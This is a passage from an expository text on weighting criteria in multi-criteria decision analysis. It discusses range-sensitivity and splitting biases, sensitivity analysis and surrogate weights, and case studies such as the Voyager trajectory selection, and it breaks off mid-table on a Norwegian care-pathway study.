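On local scales the Cavalier wins easily (Monat's text misprints the Accord's 3.0 as 0.3). The $200 difference between the cheapest and most expensive cars is worth all 10 points for price, so these weights imply that the buyer would pay only $29 for four more miles per gallon.

If the buyer was thinking of prices from $12,000 to $20,000 when giving the weights, the correct price weight for a $200 range is about 0.18, and the Accord wins. But a buyer with an index of 0.62, Fischer's figure for swing weighting, would lower the price weight only to about 0.51. The Cavalier would still beat the Accord, by 5.07 points to 4.94.

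Monat proposes that people keep their importance weights but replace local scales with fixed ones whose ends they choose themselves. If the buyer gives $20,000 a 0 and $12,000 a 10, the three cars score 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 for price, and the Accord wins with the original weights. The last row of the table shows these totals, with fuel economy scored between 12 and 35 miles per gallon. The gap is wider in Monat's own totals, 6.1 for the Accord against 4.2 and 3.9, because they use slightly different weights and leave performance and style on local scales.

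Monat then tried both methods on 42 graduate students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using the same cars at about $23,000. With importance weights and fixed scales, the Accord scored highest for everyone, and the Saturn always scored above the Cavalier. With swing weights and local scales, the Accord scored highest for 41 people, but the Cavalier scored above the Saturn for six. In a similar test with televisions, about 23% of the rankings from swing weights reversed the second and third sets. With electric guitars, where few people gave price a high swing weight, the methods hardly differed.

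Where the two methods disagreed about the cars, participants had apparently reported how important price was to them in general when asked for a swing weight. Their median swing weight for the $200 range of prices was 0.33, close to the 0.36 they gave price when asked about its general importance. Where the methods agreed, the median swing weight was 0.11.

The evidence for Monat's remedy is weaker than these percentages suggest. Monat chose examples on which local scales were likely to fail, and counted a ranking as right if it favoured the car that was better on everything except price, where the difference was less than 1%. That is reasonable for the Accord, but a buyer who would rather save $100 than gain one mile per gallon and one point of style may prefer the Cavalier to the Saturn.

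Fixed scales also require a judgement about where the ends should be, and Monat's participants disagreed widely. The price they scored 0 ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and the price they scored 10 ranged from $10,000 to $22,000. At least one participant's worst price was lower than the price of every car on the list.

An importance weight gives the right rate of exchange only if the person stating it had the same ends of the scale in mind. Monat thinks people do, but acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights for stated ranges, although Monat objects that they never asked people what the ends of the intuitive range were. Morton and Fasolo regard questions about importance as meaningless and refuse to answer them. They mention analysts who claim that the problem disappears if the two fixed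 points of the scale are a "neutral" and a "good" performance, but know of no direct test of this claim.

With swing weights on fixed scales, the combination used for the depot, there is no need to guess what people had in mind. This counts the range once, because the scale only determines which change earns 100 points, and the swing weight expresses how much that change is worth. Monat suspects that the combination would count the range twice, but didn't test it.

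### Splitting, levelling and the form of the question

The way an analyst lays out the criteria can change the weights too. If environment is split into two criteria, wetland and noise, people tend to give the pair more weight than they gave environment alone. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed five experiments on this splitting bias, all of which found it. The bias persisted even when researchers told people to avoid it. Morton and Fasolo attribute it to a general habit of spreading any quantity fairly evenly over the categories shown. In large groups, the average weight on each of *n* criteria tends towards 1/*n*.

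The same habit would pull an individual's weights towards equality. Much of the evidence for this equalising bias comes from people dividing money or probabilities rather than weighting criteria, but some experiments test weights against known values. In *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, Rezaei (2020) compared university students' estimates with the actual values, using two methods. In SMART, people start from the least important criterion and rate the others against it, while in swing weighting they start from the most important. According to Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, both methods gave too much weight to minor criteria and too little to major ones, despite their opposite starting points. In a separate study of students choosing a means of transport,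 Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan found that the size of the bias differed between the two methods.

Weights from trade-off questions adjust best to the range of each criterion, but they are biased when people stop adjusting their answers too soon. Stakeholder 1 weights cost at 0.6 and environment at 0.1, so a full swing in environment should be worth a fall in cost from £50 million to £46.7 million. If someone with these weights starts from £50 million and stops at £48 million, their answer implies that the full swing in cost is worth ten times the full swing in environment, instead of six.

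Sun and colleagues looked for this effect among 336 people who weighted three criteria for choosing an apartment. Each person answered one set of trade-off questions with their most important criterion as the yardstick, and another with their least important. The choice of yardstick changed the weights significantly, and calculating the weights from both sets of answers together reduced the bias. The researchers had expected this reduction, because stopping too soon should push the middle criterion's weight down when the most important criterion is the yardstick, and up when the least important one is.

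Fischer's participants also gave their most important criterion more weight in trade-off questions than in swing weighting or direct ratings. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, whose 2001 experiment Marttunen and colleagues review, found no difference between the three methods. Comparisons in the analytic hierarchy process usually give more uneven weights than any of these methods, though the process's scale from 1 to 9 limits how much weight one criterion can get. A person who answers consistently can give a criterion a weight of at most 0.75 when there are four criteria and 0.50 when there are ten. Nobody knows a stakeholder's true weights, so a difference between two methods in a real decision doesn't by itself show which is closer to them.

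### Weights in environmental and energy decisions

Most of these participants were students making imaginary choices. To see whether the same patterns occur in practice, Marttunen and colleagues collected 230 sets of weights from 61 applications to environmental and energy decisions, mostly about water and energy. Some sets came from one person, and others were group averages.

Many applications group the criteria into branches, such as an environmental branch. People usually weight the branches first and then divide each branch's weight among its criteria. If one branch has two criteria, another has five and all seven matter equally, the second branch should get 2.5 times the weight of the first. People tend to give the branches more similar weights, which leaves less for each criterion in the larger branch. Marttunen and colleagues call this the asymmetry bias. In 71% of 103 sets of weights,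 the average criterion in the smallest branch had more weight than the average criterion in the largest. In 20 sets, the single heaviest criterion was outside the heaviest branch, and in 17 of those it was in the smallest branch. The weights therefore depend on how the analyst grouped the criteria, though some small branches may contain criteria that really matter more.

They found no sign of the equalising bias. Among 96 sets of weights for the main criteria, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and in only 5% of sets was the lowest more than 80% of the highest. This rules out a widespread habit of giving everything the same weight, but not a partial pull towards equality, because someone whose real weights run from 0.05 to 0.6 could report weights from 0.15 to 0.43, which would still differ clearly.

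Environmental criteria averaged a weight of 0.38 against 0.22 for economic ones, and social criteria also outweighed economic ones, by 0.29 to 0.21. Analysts often invited people who cared about the environment, and few participants would have had to pay for the project, which may explain these weights. People may also think it improper to rank money above nature, or may not have considered the ranges of the criteria. In one wind farm study, a stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. The stakeholder may sincerely value acceptance that much, but someone judging only the general importance of the criteria could give the same answer.

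Marttunen and colleagues chose the cases to cover a variety of sizes and methods, and Finnish and Swiss applications are over-represented. The sample can show that patterns from the laboratory also occur in practice, but not how common they are in multi-criteria analysis as a whole. It also can't show range sensitivity, since that requires asking people for weights again after changing a scale.

### What averaging does to the errors

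Averaging greatly reduces errors that people make independently. If ten stakeholders each misjudge the weight on cost by about 0.1, some too high and some too low, the mean is typically wrong by only about 0.03. But if all ten set it 0.1 too low, the mean is also 0.1 too low, and asking more people who make the same error does not correct it.

Insufficient adjustment to the range is an error of this shared kind. Suppose again that the analyst stretches the cost scale to £70 million, but this time asks the stakeholders for new weights. The result depends on how far they adjust:

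| Index for all three stakeholders | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full adjustment) | 69.1 | 66.0 |
| 0.34 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| 0 (no adjustment) | 65.7 | 66.3 |

At von Nitzsch and Weber's average index of 0.34, B's lead is less than a third of what it should be. With no adjustment, C wins, as before. Asking more people with the same three sets of views wouldn't change these totals.

Splitting a criterion can also change the group's choice. Suppose each stakeholder starts from equal weights and moves only halfway to their real ones. With three criteria, the mean weight on environment is 0.35, close to the real mean of 0.367, and B wins. If the analyst divides environment into wetland, noise and landscape, and each site keeps its environment score on all three, their combined weight is 0.48. C then beats B by 58.2 points to 57.8, although no stakeholder's views have changed. Halfway is an arbitrary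 assumption, but any group that starts from equal weights and stops short of its real ones will give a criterion more weight after it is split.

Stakeholders who imagine different ranges are also answering different questions, so their weights are not directly comparable. Suppose stakeholder 2 gave cost a weight of 0.5 while thinking of depots costing from £30 million to £70 million. On the council's scale, which runs from £30 million to £50 million, that answer corresponds to a weight of 0.33, and stakeholder 2 prefers B to A by 56 points to 52. An analyst who uses 0.5 without adjusting it wrongly counts stakeholder 2 as preferring A and averages the weight with others given for a £20 million range. If all the stakeholders also score the sites on their own scales, their scores are no longer common, so averaging the weights is no longer the same as averaging the totals.

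Differences in imagined ranges may not cancel out either, because they can depend on who the stakeholder is. When Monat asked people where their endpoints for televisions and guitars came from, those who knew nothing about the product gave imagination as the source in 21 of their 30 answers, while self-described experts gave experience in all five of theirs. In the council's case, a building contractor knows what depots cost and a neighbour probably doesn't. If neighbours as a group imagine too wide a range of costs and contractors don't, the error will favour one side of the dispute.

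Publishing only the average makes such errors impossible to trace. In 20 of the 61 applications, Marttunen and colleagues found only a mean across all participants. An analyst who keeps the individual answers can convert each one into a money value and show it to the person who gave it. For example, stakeholder 2's weights of 0.5 for cost and 0.2 for environment imply a value of £80,000 per point of environment. If stakeholder 2 was thinking of a cost scale twice as long, that figure should look like half of what they meant.

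Analysts can also arrange the questions so that a shared bias pushes people in different directions. In trade-off questions, half the stakeholders could compare the other criteria with their most important one, and the other half with their least important one. Averaging would then cancel part of the bias if the two halves have similar preferences. Having everyone answer both sets, as Sun and colleagues did, removes the need for similar halves but takes more of each person's time.

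## Calculations of how far the ranking depends on the weights

A biased weight does harm only if correcting it would change the decision. Analysts can often check this without asking the stakeholders anything more, by using sensitivity analysis to calculate how far the weights would have to move before a different alternative came first.

### Tipping points

Sites A and B score the same for safety, so the safety weight can't affect their order. B is 40 points ahead on environment and 20 behind on cost, which gives

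V(B) − V(A) = 40 × (environment weight) − 20 × (cost weight)

B therefore beats A exactly when the environment weight is more than half the cost weight. The environment weight is 92% of the cost weight under the mean weights and 40% for stakeholder 2, who narrowly prefers A.

The same tipping point can be expressed in money. B costs £4 million more than A and scores 40 points more on environment, so B is the better choice if an environment point is worth more than £100,000. Under the mean weights, a point is worth £183,000. Councillors who distrust the weights can instead ask whether the extra protection for the wetland is worth £4 million.

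Changing the stakeholders' shares can also reverse the ranking. When stakeholders 1 and 2 have equal shares, B ranks above A only if stakeholder 3's share, *k*, exceeds one seventh, because stakeholder 3's gain from B, 30*k*, must outweigh the others' average loss, 5(1 − *k*). The plain mean gives stakeholder 3 a third, so the council could halve that share and still prefer B to A.

### Stability intervals

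A stability interval is the range over which one weight can move before the order changes. The analyst changes that weight and scales the others in proportion so that the total stays at 1. Under the mean weights, environment gets 61.1% of the weight not given to cost. If cost has a weight of *c*, B beats A when 0.611 × (1 − *c*) > *c*/2, which means *c* must be below 0.55. By the same calculation, B beats C when *c* is above 0.265.

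| Criterion | Mean weight | B stays first | Whole order (B, A, C) stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.400 | 0.265 to 0.550 | 0.393 to 0.550 |
| Safety | 0.233 | 0 to 1 | 0.179 to 1 |
| Environment | 0.367 | 0.240 to 0.491 | 0.240 to 0.373 |

B's first place is fairly secure, but a drop of 0.007 in the cost weight is enough for C to replace A in second. This matters if the council wants a reserve site in case the purchase of B falls through. Because the sites hardly differ on safety, B stays first at any safety weight, although A ties with it at a weight of 1.

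Each interval holds only if the other weights keep their proportions. If the cost weight rises to 0.54 and the environment weight falls to 0.25, both are still inside B's intervals, but A wins by 58.7 points to 57.9. A stability radius accounts for such combined changes. *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) describes it as the smallest change in the whole set of weights that puts another alternative first. At the depot, moving 0.105 of the weight from cost to environment puts C first, and moving 0.111 from environment to cost puts A first. No smaller transfer between criteria changes the winner.

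### Counting every possible set of weights

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which dates from 1998, does not require an initial set of weights. A computer draws a set of weights at random, ranks the alternatives, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which an alternative takes a given place is its rank acceptability index for that place.

With three criteria, the analyst can calculate the indices exactly, because the sets of weights that sum to 1 form a triangle with one criterion at each corner. A ranks first wherever the cost weight is more than twice the environment weight. This region covers a third of the side between the cost and environment corners and narrows to a point at the safety corner, so it takes up a third of the triangle.

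| Site | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 19.6% | 47.1% |
| B | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0% |
| C | 32.1% | 15.0% | 52.9% |

The three sites rank first almost equally often, but B never ranks last. Danielson lists regret, the gap between the chosen alternative and the best one, among the measures of a method's quality. Over all possible weights, B's regret is never more than 30 points, while A's can reach 70 and C's 60.

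These percentages treat every set of weights as equally likely, including the quarter of them that put more than half the weight on safety, although no stakeholder gives it more than 0.3. They are therefore not the chances that each site is the right one. A narrower calculation suits a group better. *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016) leaves the stakeholders' shares open, because they are hard to settle, and calculates what fraction of the possible shares favours each alternative. If the depot stakeholders keep their own weights and only the shares vary, B wins for 51% of the possible shares, A for 26% and C for 23%. The same work also considers keeping every share below half, so that no one person can impose a winner. With that limit, B wins for 90%, A for 8% and C for 1%. A council that can't agree on exact shares, but does agree that nobody should outweigh everyone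 else together, has a fairly strong reason to choose B.

The method can also be used with less precise answers from stakeholders. Vetschera, Sarabando and Dias (2014), in *Levels of incomplete information in group decision models*, simulated groups whose members gave exact values for the alternatives, only a ranking, or a ranking plus a ranking of the gaps between neighbouring alternatives by size. Adding the ranking of the gaps brought the results close to those from exact values on several measures, but they found a significant number of rank reversals when they dropped an alternative and repeated the analysis.

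### Testing the mean or testing the people

Analysts commonly raise or lower each mean weight by some percentage and see whether the winner changes. If the council's analyst raises and lowers each of the three mean weights by 25%, B wins all six tests. The analyst could truthfully report that the result is robust, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the stakeholders broadly agree, even though two of them prefer A and the third prefers C.

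The test can't detect this because it varies the environment weight only from 0.275 to 0.458, around the stakeholders' average, whereas their individual weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8.

The results differ when the calculation starts from each stakeholder's own weights. Stakeholder 1 would prefer B only if the environment weight rose from 0.1 to 0.25, and stakeholder 3 only if it fell from 0.8 to 0.45, so both firmly prefer other sites. Stakeholder 2 would switch from A to B if the weight rose by only 19%, to 0.238.

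A test around the mean shows whether a modest error in the group's weights would change the council's choice. Tests around the individual weights show whether a modest error in a person's answers would change that person's preference. The council needs both because, even if it chooses B, it should know that it is overruling two people who are sure of their views and one who is nearly indifferent.

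*Criteria for the prioritization of public health interventions for climate-sensitive vector-borne diseases* (Hongoh, Gosselin and colleagues, 2017) compares a group's ranking with those of its individual members in Quebec. Ten stakeholders each divided 100 points among 21 criteria for ranking five diseases: Lyme disease, West Nile virus, dengue, malaria and chikungunya. The researchers used PROMETHEE II, an outranking method that compares alternatives in pairs, as ELECTRE does, but produces a complete ranking with scores between −1 and 1. The group ranked West Nile virus first as a research priority, with a score of 0.08 against 0.07 for Lyme disease. Only three of the ten stakeholders ranked it first, while four put Lyme disease first and three chose malaria, which was fourth for the group.

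Hongoh and colleagues then calculated the interval over which each stakeholder's weight on each criterion could move without changing that stakeholder's top disease. For five criteria, the interval covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 for every stakeholder. But all five diseases had the same score on three of these criteria, so no weight on those three could have affected the order. Each of the other 16 criteria had an interval narrower than ten points for at least one stakeholder. The top disease was most sensitive to the weight on the recent trend in a disease's spread, which had a narrow interval for seven of the ten stakeholders.

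A narrow interval is less alarming when 21 criteria share 100 points, because the average weight is below five. One stakeholder gave the recent trend 2 points and could have given it 8, four times as many, without changing the result. But another gave it 10 points, and malaria would have lost first place if that weight had risen above 11. Hongoh and colleagues call the rankings relatively stable for many of the criteria, which is generous for a group whose top two diseases were 0.01 apart. However, Hongoh and colleagues also say that the exercise was only an illustration and not a formal list of Quebec's priorities.

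Ko, Norton and Daigger (2025), in *Evaluation of Stakeholder Assessment and Engagement Techniques for Incorporation Into Structured Decision‐Making*, studied a decision about new screens and grit chambers at a sewage works serving the Detroit area. They cut 17 alternatives to seven by removing those that gave poor results for their cost. They then interviewed four utility staff members and derived weights for four criteria: the amount of solids removed, construction cost, operating cost and a social score. They raised each person's weights by 25%, one criterion at a time, and recalculated the weighted sums.

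Ko and colleagues conclude that the changes in ranking were not significant, but the top alternative changed in three of the 16 tests, once each for interviewees B, C and D. In one of those cases they list the new winner as an alternative they had already screened out, presumably a misprint. Three in 16 is a small fraction, but a utility that will build only one of the alternatives may care about little besides which one ranks first.

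The size of the change tested also varied from person to person. Interviewee D gave construction cost a weight of 4.9% and operating cost 43.6%, so raising each by a quarter adds about one percentage point to the first and eleven to the second. Interviewee A gave operating cost 9.8%, less than a quarter of D's figure. Raising the group's average weight for operating cost by 25%, from 22.2% to 27.7%, would still leave it far below D's weight. To cover a disagreement of this size, an analyst has to run the ranking with each person's weights, as Ko and colleagues did, and show the results side by side.

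### Why equal weights sometimes do as well

Some psychologists have argued that this effort is usually unnecessary. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies in which researchers predicted an outcome from several measurements. In one, they predicted how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students, using test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the students' colleges. The admissions committee's own judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, where 1 would be perfect. Equal weights on the three measurements, once these were on a common scale, reached 0.48. The best possible weights, calculated afterwards, reached 0.54. Weights calculated from half the students and tested on the other half reached only 0.38, and random positive weights did about as well, at 0.39.

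Dawes says such problems have a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same results. For example, two people who weight a pair of uncorrelated criteria 2 to 1 and 1 to 2 get totals that correlate at 0.80.

Predictions differ from the council's decision because researchers can compare them with what happened. Nobody will ever observe the depot's true value. Still, the arithmetic of the flat maximum applies to any weighted sum, and it shows when weights matter. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, worked out the case of two criteria. The same steps give a formula for *n* criteria if their scores are equally spread out and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The proportion of the variation in a stakeholder's totals that equal weights reproduce is

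[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*] / [*r* + (1 − *r*) × S]

where S is the sum of the squares of the stakeholder's weights. Suppose a stakeholder weights 21 criteria in even steps, so that the heaviest has 21 times the weight of the lightest. If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, equal weights reproduce 99% of the variation. If the criteria are uncorrelated, they reproduce 77%. For three criteria weighted 3 to 2 to 1, the figures are 96% and 86%. Adding criteria therefore makes the weights matter less when the criteria agree with one another, but not when they are unrelated.

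Conflict between criteria has a much larger effect. McClelland found that for two criteria with a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights reproduce only about an eighth of the variation in the correctly weighted scores. At that correlation, ignoring the lighter criterion works better than equal weights whenever the heavier one's true weight exceeds 0.58.

McClelland argues that criteria normally conflict in decisions, even when they agree in general. Good students tend to have both high test scores and high grades, but a committee needs help only when one applicant has better scores and the other has better grades. Removing the alternatives that another beats on every criterion leaves a set in which the criteria conflict. Stillwell and Edwards found that removing such alternatives makes the results sensitive to the weights. McClelland estimates that the correlation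 between criteria among the remaining alternatives is usually between −0.7 and −1. The estimate rests partly on assumed shapes for the trade-off between two criteria, but two real cases fit it, with correlations of −0.87 between the quality and cost of cars and −0.98 for police bullets.

Dawes uses the same police bullet case to support equal weights. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted ammunition more likely to stop an attacker, while civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had ballistics experts rate the bullets for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Policymakers couldn't agree on weights for these criteria, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The top-ranked bullet was better than the old one in every respect, and the city council accepted it.

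The two accounts are compatible. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any positive weights would have chosen one of the eight. The weights hardly matter for avoiding a bad bullet, but they matter a great deal for choosing among the eight. Equal weights favoured the side more concerned with harm, because the ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, and giving each a third of the weight gave avoiding harm about two thirds.

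The depot decision is a difficult one because the cost and environment scores have a correlation of −0.96, and nobody would shortlist a site that was worse than another on every criterion. Equal weights give B 56.7 points and A and C 50.0 each, so they select B, as the mean weights do. However, B is not the best site for any individual stakeholder.

### Weights from a rank order

Surrogate weights take less effort than full swing weighting but more than equal weights. Stakeholders only put the swings in order, and a formula turns the order into weights. For three criteria, the rank sum method gives 3, 2 and 1 points and divides each by the total. The rank reciprocal method does the same with 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The rank order centroid is the average of all the sets of weights that fit the order. The sum reciprocal method scales the rank sum points so that the highest is 1, adds the reciprocal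 of each rank, and divides by the total.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 |
| Rank order centroid | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.522 | 0.304 | 0.174 |

Researchers test these formulas by simulating decisions. They draw "true" weights at random, give the formula only the order of those weights, and count how often the formula's weights and the true weights rank the same alternative first. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, found that the first three formulas in the table all did surprisingly well and that the rank order centroid was the most accurate. Danielson reports that many analysts had until then thought equal weights were good enough.

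Lakmayer and Danielson (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*. The ranges in the table below reflect different ways of drawing the true weights, and the last column adds information about how much more one criterion matters than the next.

| Criteria and alternatives | Equal weights | Sum reciprocal | Sum reciprocal with strengths |
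|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 66–72% | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| 6 and 6 | 54–63% | 79–85% | 85–88% |
| 9 and 9 | 47–59% | 76–84% | 81–85% |

Equal weights pick the wrong alternative in roughly a third of the smallest decisions and about half of the largest, which is still far better than a random choice, which would be right 11% of the time among nine alternatives. Knowing only the order of the weights removes at least half of those mistakes. These error rates overstate the harm done by the weaker methods, because a choice half a point worse than the best counts as much as a disastrous one.

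Simulated people may not resemble real ones. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compares eight formulas with a large sample of weights people gave in real applications. The sum reciprocal came closest on average. A simpler rule, which makes each weight 0.716 times the one before it, did equally well on three of the four measures. The rank order centroid did relatively poorly. This is only a partial test of the formulas, because the weights people gave have their own biases.

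The argument for asking stakeholders only to rank the criteria is that exact weights contain errors. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* examines this by adding random errors to simulated judgements. In some conditions, ratio judgements still led to better decisions than rank orders. Systematic errors are harder to handle. If stakeholders ignore the range of the cost scale, their ranking of the criteria can be wrong for the same reason as their numerical weights.

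The analyst can average surrogate weights across a group like any others. At the depot, stakeholders 1 and 2 rank cost first, safety second and environment last, while stakeholder 3 ranks environment first and the other two level. The rank order centroid, with the second and third weights split evenly for stakeholder 3's tie, gives mean weights of 0.472 for cost, 0.25 for safety and 0.278 for environment. B still wins, with 57.5 points to A's 55.8, but its lead is a quarter of what it was. Stakeholder 3 gave environment a weight of 0.8, but the formula gives it 0.611 because it uses only the ranking.

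## Reports of real decisions

In a real decision, people state their own preferences, whereas in a simulation the analyst programs them. The analyst can then combine people's answers by several rules to see whether the choice changes. One of the most thorough attempts to do this came from the planning of the two spacecraft now called Voyager 1 and Voyager 2.

### Ten science teams and two spacecraft

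In 1973 NASA was preparing Mariner Jupiter/Saturn 1977, a mission to send two spacecraft past both planets. About 80 scientists in 11 teams had experiments on the mission, and a trajectory that suited one team could be poor for another. *An Actual Application of Collective Choice Theory to the Selection of Trajectories* (Dyer and Miles, 1976) describes how the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, helped the teams choose trajectories. Dyer and Miles also wrote a chapter about it for *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (Bell, Keeney and Raiffa, eds., 1977).

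Each alternative was a pair of trajectories, one for each spacecraft. The laboratory's engineers proposed 40 pairs, and the teams dropped about ten and added six. They repeated this until every team liked several of the 32 pairs on the list. Each of the ten teams that NASA had appointed by then ranked all 32 and assigned them utilities, using gambles between its best and worst pairs.

Such utilities don't show how much each team had at stake, so the analysts also asked each team to compare its worst pair with a gamble between its best pair and a mission that returned no data. The infrared team gave its worst pair a utility of 0.75. The planetary radio astronomy team gave its worst pair 0.10, which means it valued that pair the same as a 10% chance of its best pair and a 90% chance of no data. Its utilities covered a range 3.6 times as wide as the infrared team's, so its preferences counted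 3.6 times as much in a plain sum.

Dyer and Miles suspected that some teams had set low values on purpose to gain influence. The analysts therefore repeated the calculation with every team's utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In a third version, the Project Scientist, who coordinated the teams, set the value of the worst pairs at 0.6 for teams that needed data mainly from the planetary encounters and 0.8 for teams that also collected data on the way.

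Neither NASA nor the scientists thought the experiments were equally valuable. But the Project Manager didn't want to cause quarrels, and the teams preferred equal shares. The analysts also tried doubling the shares of the teams that relied on the encounters. Three scales and two sets of shares gave six weighted sums. The analysts added two products of the utilities and a rank sum, which works like the Borda count. The four leading pairs came out in these places:

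| Rule | Pair 31 | Pair 26 | Pair 29 | Pair 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of the teams' own utilities, equal shares | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The five other sums | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Product of the teams' own utilities | 1 (tie) | 1 (tie) | 3 | 4 |
| Product on the Project Scientist's scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All nine rules ranked the same three pairs highest, but they disagreed more about the lower ranks. Pair 10 came fifth under one product rule and fourteenth under the other, although the two rules differed only in the value they gave the worst pairs.

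The products come from John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which the parties maximise the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. The solution to Nash's original model can be a lottery between two outcomes. *The Use of the Nash Bargaining Model in Trajectory Selection* (1976), a companion study of the spacecraft's path near Saturn's moon Titan, questioned what such a lottery would mean in practice and whether Nash's idea of fairness was the right standard.

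The analysts left out majority voting because they feared a cycle. When Dyer and Miles applied it to the ten leading pairs, they found no cycle, and pair 26 came first. On the published rankings, pair 26 beat pair 31 by five teams to four, with one team indifferent. Pair 31 had the better rank sum because most of the teams that preferred 26 ranked it only one or two places above 31, while the cosmic ray team ranked 31 nearly ten places above 26.

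The rank sum, which adds up each pair's places so that the lowest total wins, also produced a rank reversal. Pair 29 beat pair 26 by 75 to 75.5, but without pair 10, which was never a contender, pair 26 would have won by 72.5 to 73.

The team leaders met for two days in October 1973. They first discussed what each team needed from a trajectory, but found no way to trade these needs off against each other, so they asked to see the analysis. Most then preferred one of the top three pairs. The imaging team's leader disliked pair 29, which that team had ranked nineteenth, but would accept either of the others. The cosmic ray team could also accept pair 26, which it had ranked between seventeenth and eighteenth, because that pair's utility was only 0.03 below that of pair 31.

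The radio science team had the most reason to complain, because its answers had no effect on the choice among the favourites. It had singled out eight pairs and tied the other 24, including all the favourites, for last place. At the meeting, its leader said for the first time that the team preferred pair 26 to pair 31. The group provisionally chose pair 26, and the engineers worked overnight to improve it for radio science without spoiling it for the other teams. The teams approved the new version the next morning, and the Project Manager accepted it.

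Seven of the nine rules had ranked pair 31 first, so the group did not simply accept the result that most rules gave. The calculations reduced 32 pairs to three, and the discussion then revealed a preference that the questionnaire had not captured and an alternative that had not been on the list.

Most of the scientists thought they would have reached the same choice without the analysis. Dyer and Miles doubted it, because the teams had not agreed on a trajectory pair despite several earlier chances. An earlier pair that everyone had assumed was satisfactory came twenty-eighth in the rank sum.

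The choice set a standard for designing the mission rather than the final flight plan. Charles Kohlhase, who became mission design manager in 1974, recalls in *The Stories Behind the Voyager Mission* (Rayl, 2002) that his team spent six to eight months narrowing down thousands of possible trajectories. They settled on a plan in which one spacecraft would concentrate on the moons Io and Titan, and the other would go on to Uranus and Neptune if the first succeeded.

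Each team valued whole trajectory pairs for its own experiment and never weighted any criteria, so the case is evidence about combining people's totals, not their weights. Combining totals is equivalent to combining weights only when everyone accepts the same scores, and here a pair that was excellent for one team could be useless to another. In the discussion printed in Bell and colleagues' book, the psychologist Amos Tversky objected that the analysts had taken the teams as given instead of asking what information the mission should collect. Dyer replied that the teams disliked talking about objectives, because nobody had been to those planets before.

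### Three cases with less conflict

Health services have published several analyses in which stakeholders weighted the criteria. *Developing a prioritisation framework in an English Primary Care Trust* (Wilson, Rees and Fordham, 2006) describes work with one of the bodies that then bought health care for local populations in England. About 20 clinicians, managers and people from social services and voluntary organisations met in October 2003 and split into five mixed groups. Each group divided 100 points among seven criteria, and the analysts averaged the results. The participants then scored four invented proposals from 0 to 10, where 5 meant no change from the current service.

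| Criterion | Mean weight | Acute service | Prevention | Screening | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 0.198 | 6.4 | 5 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Quality of life | 0.182 | 7.6 | 7 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Prevention | 0.156 | 4.6 | 10 | 6 | 3.7 |
| Effectiveness | 0.150 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Priorities | 0.126 | 4.8 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Access and equity | 0.118 | 8.6 | 4 | 9 | 3.3 |
| Process | 0.070 | 4.6 | 5 | 9 | 0.7 |
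| Total | | 6.21 | 5.45 | 7.87 | 3.05 |

Wilson and colleagues then replaced the mean weights with each group's own. Four groups' weights gave the same ranking as the mean. The fifth group weighted prevention so heavily that the prevention programme ranked slightly ahead of the acute service. If the other weights keep their proportions, this happens once prevention has more than 26% of the weight, compared with 15.6% in the mean. The same group gave no weight to process, which covered matters such as feasibility and political acceptability, so a geometric mean would have removed that criterion for all five groups.

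The trust planned to fund proposals in order of their cost per point of benefit. On that measure the prevention programme, at £21,600, overtook the acute service, at £100,000, and no group's weights changed the order. Wilson and colleagues took this as a sign that the ranking was robust, but the invented costs settled the order, and no weights could have changed it. To overtake prevention, the acute service would need 4.6 times its score, and even on effectiveness, its best criterion by comparison, it has only three times the score.

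The screening programme ranked first because it would save £7.8 million. However, dividing a saving by benefit gives an odd result, since a programme that saved the same amount but did half as much good would seem twice as attractive.

*Evaluating an integrated care pathway for frail elderly patients in Norway* (Islam, Ruths and colleagues, 2021) compared usual care with a programme that gave each patient a named contact and involved their doctor early. The weights for the eight criteria came from an online experiment in which 122 to 180 people from each of five stakeholder groups chose between possible outcomes of care. The scores were the same for every group. The table gives three of the eight weights and the totals, and its last row averages the five groups.

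| Group | Enjoyment of life | Physical functioning | Cost | New programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.249 | 0.178 | 0.023 | 0.728 | 0.685 |
| Partners and other carers | 0.273 | 0.107 | 0.017 | 0.728 | 0.685 |
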